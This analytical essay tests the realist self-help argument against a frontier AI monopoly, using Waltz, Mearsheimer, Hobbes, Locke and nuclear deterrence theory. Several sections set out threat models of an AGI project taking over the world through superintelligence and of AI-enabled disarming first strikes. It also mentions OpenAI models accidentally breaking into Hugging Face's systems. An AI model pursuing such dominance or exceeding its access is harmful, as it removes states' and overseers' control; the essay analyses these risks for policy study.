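# The self-help argument against entrusting national security to a frontier AI monopoly

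## The argument and the realist idea of self-help

Under a frontier AI monopoly, one state, coalition or international body would have the sole right, or simply the sole ability, to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems existing at a given time. A charter, meaning the founding treaty or rules, would set out what the monopolist may and may not do. People propose such a monopoly mainly because they fear a race to develop AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Developers in a race lose ground to rivals when they spend time on safety tests. A sole developer would have no rivals and could take the time the tests need.

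Proposals differ over who the monopolist should be. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is a tentative research note on the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people do. It leans towards a coalition of democracies under a temporary charter, citing the satellite consortium Intelsat as a precedent. The alternatives are a body open to every state and a single government acting alone.

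Against all of these stands an objection from realism, the school of international relations that explains world politics by the competition of states for power and security. It runs in four steps:

1. No authority stands above states to enforce the agreements they make.
2. A state without frontier AI would be defenseless against the monopolist.
3. The charter cannot bind the monopolist.
4. No state may stake its survival on a promise that nobody can enforce.

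Therefore no state can entrust its security to the monopolist, and each must keep frontier AI of its own.

The claim that the charter cannot bind the monopolist requires more than the absence of a higher authority. That absence rules out enforcement from above, but the monopolist might still be able to bind itself, and the argument fails if it can. The stakes are higher because everyone else is defenseless. If they were not, a broken charter would be like other diplomatic losses, and a state could take the risk. Membership in the project does not change much. Forethought's researchers suggest fixed and weighted votes, partly to make the project acceptable to the United States, and a small member outvoted by larger ones is in the same position as an outsider for that decision.

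The conclusion combines a refusal to trust the monopoly with a frontier system for every state, but only the refusal follows directly. A state that refuses could still join others in a shared project, or press for a world in which nobody builds frontier AI. The case for a frontier system in every state also needs the premise that only its own system would protect a state, and most governments could not afford one anyway.

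### Anarchy and self-help

Realists use "anarchy" to mean the lack of a central authority above states, without implying chaos or lawlessness (Dunne and Schmidt 2014). Trade, treaties and long stretches of peace are all possible under anarchy.

Kenneth Waltz gave the idea its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He divided political systems into hierarchies, where some members command and others obey, and anarchies, where the members are formally equal. In a hierarchy people can specialize. A farmer doesn't need to keep a militia, because the police and the army provide protection. In an anarchy states cannot safely hand over that job, because no one else has a duty to do it. Each must practice self-help, which means providing for its own security, so states as different as Belgium and Brazil each keep an army, a treasury and courts. Waltz compared them to firms in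 a market, which no one orders to stay solvent but which disappear if they neglect to.

Waltz argued that states hold back from a division of labor that would make them richer if it would also make them more dependent, and that they consider who will gain more as well as whether they will gain. Forethought's researchers want the monopolist to give outsiders major benefits from AGI, along with credible reassurances about their sovereignty. On Waltz's account, the benefits alone would not determine whether outsiders accept this arrangement, however large they were.

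John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) also starts from anarchy but describes a harsher world. He adds four assumptions: every great power has some capacity to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they act rationally. In *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), an interview in the journal *International Relations*, he explained that Waltz had left out the uncertainty about intentions and that the theory does not work without it. If states want only to survive, and nobody has cause to think otherwise, they have no reason to fear each other. They have reason to fear when they cannot rule out that a neighbor is an aggressor or will become one. Anarchy then matters because a threatened state has no higher authority to call for help. Mearsheimer named this the 911 problem, after the American emergency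 number.

The amendment helps the argument about AI, which no longer has to assume a wicked monopolist. A state weighing the charter has to consider future governments. Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, recalls how quickly alignments change. In 1945 the United States was fighting Japan with China as its ally, and within five years Japan had become the ally and China the adversary.

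Self-help concerns who will act when a state is in danger, while selfishness concerns whose welfare its government cares about. A government that gave a tenth of its revenue to poorer countries would still have to arrange its own defense. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and Mearsheimer adds to the confusion with the line "It pays to be selfish in a self-help world." *Losers locked in an endless game*, a critical review of his 2001 book in Times Higher Education, singles out that line as the book's governing dictum.

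Self-help does not require autarky, or producing everything at home, either. Waltz noted in 2000 that in a world of more than two great powers, states rely on alliances as well as on their own efforts. Mearsheimer calls most alliances "temporary marriages of convenience" and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while competing everywhere else. On this view, a prudent state avoids depending on anything it could not survive losing. It can rely on an ally, which it can replace or do without for a while, but not on a monopolist, which it cannot replace.

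The rule that no state may stake its survival on an unenforceable promise also depends on what counts as survival. Mearsheimer defines survival broadly, as a state keeping its territory, population and resources, and its ability to decide its own political fate at home and abroad. Under that definition, a monopolist could end a state's survival without hurting anyone. Forethought's researchers imagine a project that maneuvers other governments into doing what it wants without military force. A country maneuvered this way would keep its people and borders but no longer run its own policy.

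The numbered argument is ambiguous about what "survival" means. If it means escaping destruction, few people would dispute a rule against risking it on a promise, but the argument's defenders must then show that the monopolist might destroy states. If it means full political autonomy, the monopolist threatens it almost by existing, but the rule becomes doubtful, since governments do trade away some autonomy for money or safety, as members of the European Union have done for decades. The argument needs a single meaning throughout, and the most defensible one is probably in between, where survival means avoiding a loss of autonomy so deep that the state could never reverse it.

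Mearsheimer's answer to those who think a betrayal is unlikely is that people worry about disasters even at low odds, because the consequences are so horrible. That is a fair point, but the same reasoning applies to an uncontrolled race, which may also carry a small chance of something horrible. A state therefore cannot use this reasoning alone to choose which of the two dangers to risk.

It is also unclear whether the rule is a prediction or advice. Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, objects that in Mearsheimer's theory the need to survive limits what states can do, but the theory offers little guidance on how policymakers should deal with the consequences. "No state can entrust its security to the monopolist" can be read either way. If it is a prediction, a single state that signs the charter refutes it. It can stand as advice even if many states sign, but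 defending it then requires showing that signing is worse for a state than its outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses.

Realism is also a theory about states, but companies build most frontier AI. Mearsheimer said in an interview that his theory leaves out non-state actors such as al-Qaeda and would explain less if he included them. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI would therefore fit the theory poorly, though perhaps only briefly. Forethought's researchers expect the company's home government to step in once the stakes become clear, since it starts with far more hard power and can watch what the company does. If they are right, a state would end up controlling the monopoly, and realist reasoning would apply.

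### The security dilemma and the quarrel among realists

A state that arms out of fear gives its neighbors a reason to arm, and their arming confirms the fear. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and it can arise even when no one wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defense and when offensive and defensive tools look alike. Frontier AI seems to meet the second condition. A system that finds flaws in a country's own power grid so that engineers can fix them can find the same flaws in a neighbor's grid. A charter that limited the monopolist to defensive work would therefore reassure outsiders less than its drafters might hope.

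The argument's conclusion also has a drawback because of the security dilemma. If every capable state keeps its own frontier AI, each state feels threatened by the others' programs, and the race that a monopoly was supposed to stop continues. Realists tend to accept this. Waltz argued that states can see a bad outcome coming and still fail to avoid it, because none of them can change the system by acting alone.

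A monopolist might try to escape the dilemma by showing that it means well. Mearsheimer's interviewers raised a similar possibility in 2006, arguing that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had cut the forces best suited to a surprise attack and slowly convinced the West that he was no threat. Mearsheimer credited Soviet weakness instead, pointing to the collapse first of the empire in Eastern Europe and then of the Soviet Union itself. He conceded, however, that proof that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow". The dates give the interviewers some support, since Margaret Thatcher was already saying in November 1988, a year before the Berlin Wall fell, that the Cold War was over. But even if the interviewers are right, Gorbachev's example offers little help to a monopolist. The West believed him because he also gave up weapons, and a monopolist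 could not give up its lead in AI to prove its good faith and remain a monopolist.

Realists who accept self-help disagree about how much power is enough. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's 2001 book, divides them into those who think that states satisfice, or stop at a sufficient amount of power, and those who think that states maximize it. Waltz is in the first group, known as defensive realists. They argue that a state that seeks too much power frightens others into combining against it and ends up less safe. Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argues that the safest position is that of a hegemon, a state so strong that no rival can seriously challenge it, and that great powers take opportunities to move towards that position when the likely gains justify it.

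Both schools advise a state outside the monopoly to avoid dependence, but they disagree about the would-be monopolist. A defensive realist would advise it not to try, since the attempt will unite everyone else against it. An offensive realist would expect it to try if it could. Mearsheimer said in the interview that, speaking as an American, in an ideal world only the United States would have nuclear weapons. He stopped short of recommending this because of what it would take to disarm everyone else. Realism therefore gives states outside a monopoly a reason to object to it, but it contains no general objection to monopolies.

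Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) studies alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and concludes that states balance against threats, which depend on closeness, offensive capability and apparent intentions as well as power. Unlike a pure balance-of-power theory, this explains why most of the rich countries during the Cold War sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union, which was nearer to many of them and looked more aggressive. If Walt is right, a monopolist that others see as benign might provoke little resistance, and the claim that no state can accept a monopoly is too strong.

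Yet the states in Walt's cases could switch allies, as Egypt did when it moved from the Soviet camp to the American one in the 1970s. A government can judge a powerful friend by its current intentions as long as it can find another friend when those intentions change. But an AI monopolist might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to get its way against all others and keep doing so. A state that then came to see it as a threat would have no one left to turn to. It would have to balance against the monopolist before the threat appeared, or give up the option. Distance would also protect states less than it did in Walt's cases, because software doesn't need ships to cross oceans.

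Walt also allowed that weak states with no available allies will sometimes bandwagon, which means joining the stronger side in the hope of mercy or a share of the gains. Mearsheimer insists that this is rare and that we live in "a balancing world, not a bandwagoning one". Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he and other realists argued that the war would make Iran and North Korea redouble their efforts to get nuclear weapons, while neoconservatives expected the two to give in. He counts the outcome as a success for realism. But Iran and North Korea had weapons programs to speed up. A country with no serious prospect of frontier AI has much less to speed up, and it may sign the charter simply because it has no better offer.

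### Whether a monopolist would end anarchy

The argument's first two steps are in tension. If the monopolist can overpower any state, it can also force any state to keep its treaties. States would then have an authority above them, so anarchy would be over, and the rule of self-help, which applies under anarchy, would lose its basis. Someone who favors the monopoly could argue that either an enforcer exists and self-help is obsolete, or none exists and the monopolist is weaker than the argument claims, so other states are not defenseless.

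Realist writings give limited help because realists mostly assume that no state will dominate the world. Mearsheimer wrote in 2001, in a passage quoted by the Virginia Quarterly Review, that because no state is likely to achieve global hegemony "the world is condemned to perpetual great-power competition". He allowed one exception, which he thought improbable, in which a state gained clear nuclear superiority and could destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would be an exception of the same kind, but he does not expect one in his latest article. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) forecasts that the United States, China and Russia will remain the three great powers for the next fifty years, according to a summary of the same name in India's World.

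Nuclear weapons are a precedent for the other possibility, that a revolutionary technology leaves anarchy in place. In 2000 Waltz called their arrival the greatest change of its kind in modern history, but added that international politics "remains a self-help arena". They changed how some states protect themselves but left the structure of the system intact. However, the American monopoly on them lasted only four years, and several states have held them for most of the nuclear age. Waltz's description would probably fit frontier AI if several actors held it, but might not if only one did.

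Timing offers one way out of the dilemma. States would have to accept or reject the charter before the monopoly exists, while anarchy still holds and each can still act for itself. Self-help is then a rule for deciding whether to enter an arrangement they could not leave. Waltz wrote in 1979 that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war", because states would fight over who controlled it. Forethought's researchers, who are sympathetic to a joint project, similarly worry that states outside a project on its way to becoming a world government are more likely to steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

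The timing reply explains why a state should resist the monopoly before it forms, but it is no use to a state already living under one, because a defenseless state cannot help itself.

A stronger response is that the monopolist could hold Japan to a promise made to South Korea, but neither country could hold the monopolist to a promise of its own. Jackson and Sørensen note in *Realism*, a textbook chapter, that realists see a hierarchy of power among states even while they describe the international system as anarchic, since power is not the same as authority. A monopolist would stand at the top of that hierarchy without answering to anyone. Forethought's researchers point out that the project could choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models, but the choice would be its own. The first step is therefore safer if it claims only that no authority exists that could enforce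 the charter against the monopolist, which remains true even if anarchy among all the other states has ended.

### Hobbes, Locke and the lions

The debate over whether a supreme power makes its subjects safe is much older than realism. Thomas Hobbes defended such a power in *Leviathan* (1651). Without a common power to keep people in awe, he argued, each has reason to fear the rest and to strike first, and even those content with what they have must live as if at war. Promises do not help, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy is for everyone to hand over their right to govern themselves to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. The subjects make this covenant with one another, and the sovereign promises them nothing in return, so it has no contract to break.

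Hobbes's argument, applied to states instead of persons, is close to the case for a frontier AI monopoly. The AI race is the state of war, in which no rival can trust another to slow down, and a single holder of the decisive technology ends it. Hobbes did not extend the argument to states himself. He described kings as standing like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other, but he thought this condition was bearable for states and not for individuals, because people within each state's borders could still work and trade. He also based his argument on a rough equality, in which the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. States that could still hurt a rival badly would share that equality, but it would not extend to a monopolist with a decisive strategic advantage.

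John Locke replied in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). In section 93, he imagines people leaving the state of nature by agreeing that all but one of them will live under laws, while that one keeps his old liberty, "increased with power, and made licentious by impunity". To think people would accept such terms, he writes, is to suppose them so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes yet "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". In a later section, he argues that people who submit to an absolute ruler have disarmed themselves and armed him, and that a man is worse off facing the arbitrary will of one commander of a hundred thousand men than that of a hundred thousand separate individuals.

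The self-help argument is Locke's objection with states in place of men. The polecats are rival states, which are dangerous but can be resisted. The lion is the monopolist, and the charter is its promise not to harm them. Locke also supplies the principle behind the narrower first step. He says that people leave the state of nature by setting up a judge on earth with authority to settle their disputes and redress their injuries, and that wherever they have no such judge to appeal to, "there they are still in the state of nature". An absolute monarch and a subject have no such judge between them, so they remain in the state of nature towards each other, however orderly relations among the subjects have become. A frontier AI monopolist and a state without frontier AI would stand in the same relation. Self-help would still be the rule between them, but only the monopolist would be able to practise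 it.

Locke wanted a government under law, with a legislature separate from the executive and a people entitled to resist if their rulers betrayed their trust. Applied to states, his objection to absolute rule counts against an absolute monopolist but not a limited one. To rule out a limited monopolist as well, the self-help argument needs the further claim that the charter cannot bind it. There is reason to think states would be worse placed than Locke's citizens. The right to resist is useful when the ruler depends on soldiers and taxpayers who can refuse to obey, and a monopolist that ran its economy and army with AI would depend on them much less.

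Hobbes had an answer to critics of this sort. He wrote that human life is never without some inconvenience, and that the worst people suffer under any government is slight compared with the miseries of civil war. The argument over AI, like the older one, depends largely on which danger is greater. Locke could call the ordinary dangers of the state of nature polecats because a person might survive them. Many who want a monopoly believe that a race could end in AI systems that nobody controls, which would be a disaster for every state at once. If they are right, the race is much more dangerous than Locke's polecats, and a government that turns to the monopolist to escape it may be making a terrible choice, but it would not be foolish to do so.

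### Carney's speech at Davos

Political leaders also appeal to self-help, as Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, did at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that the rules-based order was in the middle of "a rupture, not a transition" and that great powers had turned trade, finance and supply chains into weapons. He argued that countries were mistaken to hope compliance would keep them safe. "When the rules no longer protect you, you must protect yourself," he said. He added that Canada would double its defense spending by the end of the decade and was speeding up investment in energy, minerals and AI.

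Much of this, including the suspicion of bandwagoning, could come from a realist textbook. Carney said that when a middle power (a state with real weight but no frontier AI of its own) negotiates alone with a hegemon, it ends up with "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". That is close to what Mearsheimer means by losing political autonomy without losing territory. Carney mentioned AI in only one sentence, saying that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the giant cloud-computing companies).

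Carney stopped short of concluding that every state should provide for itself alone. "A world of fortresses will be poorer, more fragile and less sustainable," he warned, and he argued that countries could share the cost of autonomy, because investing together in resilience is cheaper than each building its own fortress. He also called Canada's commitment to NATO's mutual defense clause unwavering. The speech is therefore mixed evidence for the self-help argument. It shows the head of government of a close American ally refusing to rest his country's security on rules that the strongest can ignore. But it does not support the demand that each state keep its own frontier AI, and Carney's preference for pooling is easy to understand for a country of Canada's size. He was also speaking mostly about tariffs and supply chains, where a country that misjudges its partners can recover.

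## Would a state without frontier AI be defenseless?

The second step of the self-help argument is that a state without frontier AI would be defenseless against the monopolist, and could not recover from misplaced trust as it might in a trade dispute. Much of the evidence people offer for this supports only the lesser claims that the state would be weaker than the monopolist or would depend on it.

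Many states survive despite being weaker than others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of Russia on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what the United States can make Russia do. A state is dependent when someone else controls something it needs, as foreign users of American AI models learned when they lost access in June 2026. Dependence hurts, but a dependent state can often stockpile, switch suppliers or offer something in return.

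A state is defenseless only if it can neither stop the monopolist from taking what it wants nor do enough harm in return to make the taking not worthwhile, and has no time to acquire the means to do either. A frontier AI monopoly would almost certainly make other states weaker, and would probably make them dependent. But a weaker or dependent state could still respond if the monopolist broke its charter. The self-help argument applies fully only if the monopoly would leave a state defenseless, which depends on the state's weapons.

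### Decisive strategic advantage and the first AGI project

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) follows an unpublished manuscript by Coates in requiring that a decisive strategic advantage hold "across all levers of power". One well-defended rival is enough to deny the leader that advantage. But a monopolist that could not overpower Russia might still overpower Germany, so some states could be unsafe even if nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage.

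Forethought's note on world government explains how the first project to build AGI might gain such an advantage:

1. Suppose developers can make AI systems do what they are told. Someone must then decide what the first AGI will obey, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would control the AGI and the systems that the AGI goes on to build.
2. If AGI speeds up AI research enough, it soon produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Forethought's researchers call this rapid climb an intelligence explosion.
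3. Superintelligence puts the project so far ahead that it has a decisive strategic advantage, unless others check it quickly.
4. The project then determines what happens next for the world, which makes it a world government in practice.

These powers include automating more than 99 percent of the economy, raising an army very quickly, disarming other militaries without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from building superintelligence. The note calls this speculative and attaches three conditions. Progress has to be fast, so that others have little time to react. It has to last long enough to produce systems far more capable than today's. And it has to be concentrated, so that the project can continue without suppliers or partners who might refuse to help. The note concludes only that we cannot rule out these conditions. The second step of the self-help argument is a stronger claim, because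 it is about what would happen rather than what might.

However, a charter could partly substitute for these conditions. In an open race, followers copy the leader and its lead tends to shrink. A charter that forbids everyone else to develop frontier AI removes the followers, so even slow progress could open a wide gap over a decade or two. The observation that technological leads rarely last is therefore a good reply to fears about the winner of a race, but a weaker one to fears about a monopolist with a legal right to stay ahead.

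Forethought's researchers also say other countries might check a leading state by threatening war or withholding essential chipmaking components until it gave them its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A consortium would be harder to check, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. For example, the Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it has leverage over a project even as an outsider, but if it joined, it would use its vote instead. The researchers favor a consortium partly because its members could stop one government from turning it into a dictatorship, but this design also gives outsiders less bargaining power.

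### Disarming a nuclear power

The best protection for a state without frontier AI is a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate with devastating force. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published for RAND, an American research organization, and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, includes a chapter on nuclear weapons by the political scientist James Fearon. He argues that before 1945, a state as small and poor as North Korea would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion too dangerous, even for a country with thousands more warheads.

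Fearon compares wars between conventional powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome. On this view, a monopolist could grow very rich and still be unable to invade North Korea. But a nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are very high. North Korea would not start a nuclear war over a tariff, so a patient monopolist could press for many concessions that are each too small to justify one.

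How sure must an attacker be before a first strike makes sense? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AGI race, includes a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of acting. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

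If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with even odds of success needs a prize worth more than 102. At 90 percent odds the prize need only exceed about 12, and at 99 percent about 2. Deterrence is therefore very strong against an attacker with serious doubts but surprisingly weak against one who is nearly certain of success, so the dispute is about whether AI could make an attacker nearly certain. The model can't settle this, because it assumes what the second step has to establish, that a state which falls behind in the AGI race has no second strike because the leader will dominate it in every domain.

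In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani listed three ways to remove a second-strike capability: destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that command them, and shooting down whatever the enemy launches. Any one of these could in theory be enough, but an attacker would probably combine them so that one made up for the failures of another.

An attacker has to find the weapons to destroy them, and submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines a large fleet of satellites, some using radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines and others using lasers that can detect a submarine within 200 meters of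 the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar satellites could also track the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles.

The hiders can respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, building dummy launchers, driving the real ones faster and hanging netting over roads. Winter-Levy pointed out that many of these measures need no advanced technology. This matters for the second step, because a state without frontier AI can still use nets and decoys.

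An attacker could also target command networks. Jim Mitre of RAND warned the US Senate in 2025 about a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to launch a cyberattack in return. Preventing a nuclear response would be harder. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers about 700 meters underground. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without seeming to start the war, and an outage would only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may contain an order to retaliate if the captain concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

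In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) adds that no AGI could reliably get past an air gap, which keeps a computer physically disconnected from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm did cross an air gap at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive someone carried in, and damaged centrifuges there. But that operation took years to prepare, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

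Missile defense is the least likely of the three to work. Warheads travel at about twenty times the speed of sound, and an interceptor has less than half an hour to hit one. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one. Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests a desperate state could smuggle small devices into the attacker's country, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

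Pimpale answers that most of these obstacles are a matter of money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI, while its rivals still pay the old prices. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000 each, cheap enough for the leader to buy in huge numbers.

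Even a tenfold cut would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from parts and production. Pimpale expects savings there too, but factories and materials are harder to automate than office work.

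He also sets a demanding test for the attacker. It must prevent the enemy from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack, find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, stop the missiles that survive, and overcome its own leaders' horror of using nuclear weapons. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of success against each of the submarines, launchers and silos would destroy all three only about 86 percent of the time, if the chances were independent. They might not be, since one breakthrough in sensors could help with several tasks. Still, the calculation suggests why Patell and Guest say that a decisive strategic advantage would require many difficult technical conditions to hold together. The attacker has that advantage only if the harm it expects from retaliation is acceptable, and they report that Coates thinks this unlikely.

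How much damage is unacceptable is a political judgment. Most academic theorists of deterrence think losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A monopolist that took the second view could be willing to strike, or could threaten to, without a perfect plan.

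Timing is the weakest point in the case for deterrence. Countermeasures work only if states adopt them before the attacker can exploit the gap, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that strategic weapons generally take very long to modify. A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. In that scenario, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond what the designers expected at the end of the submarine's life. Some advances would also be invisible. Other countries would notice thousands of new satellites, but they might not notice that an AI system had learned to find their launchers in pictures the monopolist already had. Lalwani conceded that a very fast takeoff could change the whole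 calculation.

States that fear such a moment may protect themselves in dangerous ways. They could disperse their weapons, let junior officers launch them or automate the decision to launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated retaliation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Such a state would not be defenseless, but its defenses would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend less drastic preparations. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Their advice makes sense only if a state that comes second still has some means of defense.

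### Drones, persuasion and growth

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others have more to fear from routes to dominance that don't involve disarming anyone's missiles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) surveys writers who expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power, a position it calls the dominance doctrine. The routes these writers describe include drone swarms and an explosion in factory output. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects older militaries to be "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

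Weisiger doubts that a state without frontier AI would be defenseless, mainly because of evidence from the war in Ukraine. As drones became more important there, both armies countered them with jamming and netting. A force that relied on drones would lose them quickly and need constant resupply, so factory output would limit what even a brilliant AI commander could do. Fearon adds that better targeting probably favors the defender, since attacking troops have to cross open ground. But Russia and Ukraine can buy or copy much of the same equipment, which is one reason each has kept up with the other. A monopolist's opponent could copy far less, and if AI had automated the monopolist's factories, the monopolist would have the advantage in resupply.

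Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose its preferred form of government on either. This limit on military power applies only partly to a frontier AI monopolist, because those wars required American soldiers to keep risking their lives among a hostile population. A monopolist might use machines instead, or might not want to govern the country at all. If it wanted only to disarm a rival by destroying its data centers and keeping them from reopening, it could do most of that from the air, without having to control the population.

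Manipulation could succeed without any army. Fearon accepts that little could be done if AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, but he considers the idea fanciful and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. Even if both are right, the danger could be serious, because a monopolist would not need foreigners to obey it. The division Fearon expects could leave a country unable to agree on its own defense, which would make it an easier opponent.

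Economic growth is the slowest of the routes. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates what happens to an early lead in AGI and finds two robust outcomes. In one, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In the other, the lead keeps growing, because using AI yields data for improving it and the profits pay for infrastructure that rivals cannot match. This can happen even without AI that can improve itself. The follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and accepting a charter would mean giving up that chance.

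Wealth does not automatically become power, however. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it do much. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a state would have to find uses for AGI that worked and were worth their cost. But North Korea has nuclear weapons. If a state had none, a much richer monopolist could spend its money on weapons that the state could not counter.

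### Britain, Japan and Costa Rica

Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear weapons and normally has one on patrol. An attacker would only have to follow that one boat and hit the others in port, which makes Britain's deterrent more fragile than America's. Even so, the attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying them all, because a missed submarine could destroy several cities. Britain also draws its Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the United States. If the United States were the monopolist, Britain would depend on it for the upkeep of those missiles, but the ones already at sea would still work. Britain would therefore not be defenseless when a monopoly began, though it might become so years later if the monopolist learned to track submarines and Britain failed to adapt.

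Japan has modern conventional forces and no nuclear weapons. It could inflict heavy losses on an invading fleet, which would have to cross the sea under fire, and it could protect its conventional missiles by hiding and moving them, as nuclear states do with theirs. But Japan could not threaten the monopolist's cities with anything like nuclear retaliation. A monopolist with a large enough lead could shut down Japan's power grid, sink its ships and block its ports without landing a soldier. Japan would retain some leverage through the materials and machines it supplies to chipmakers, unless the monopolist had learned to make its own. The argument's second step is close to true for Japan and most other middle powers, provided that the monopolist's lead is large and its supply chain is secure.

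Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. Any great power could already overrun it with ordinary weapons, so it is defenseless against them even without a frontier AI monopoly. It is safe at present because nobody has much reason to attack it and an attacker would face trouble from other governments. A monopoly would affect Costa Rica mainly by weakening those governments. Costa Rica might reasonably think it had little to lose by signing the charter, since it has not relied on self-help for its security for decades.

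### The size of the leads in 2026

The clearest evidence of a lead comes from computer security. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could already find and exploit software flaws on its own, had helped researchers discover better attacks on two cryptographic schemes. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

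Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's most powerful abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI was thus deciding who could use a dangerous tool, as a monopolist would on a larger scale.

In July, OpenAI's models had also accidentally broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) coverage of an open letter on AI and cyber defense. The letter's signatories expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the following months, but said AI was also giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. The break-in shows that models can get into a technology company's systems without anyone intending it, but it is poor evidence about military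 command networks, which their owners guard much more closely and keep partly offline.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by only months. Armed forces usually take years to absorb a new technology, so a gap of months would seldom decide a war. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues also quote on this point, thinks such a gap could decide one if AI began to improve itself very quickly. The months-long estimate also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, and a charter would ban the trailing developers who keep the gap small.

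In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption built to resist quantum computers. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

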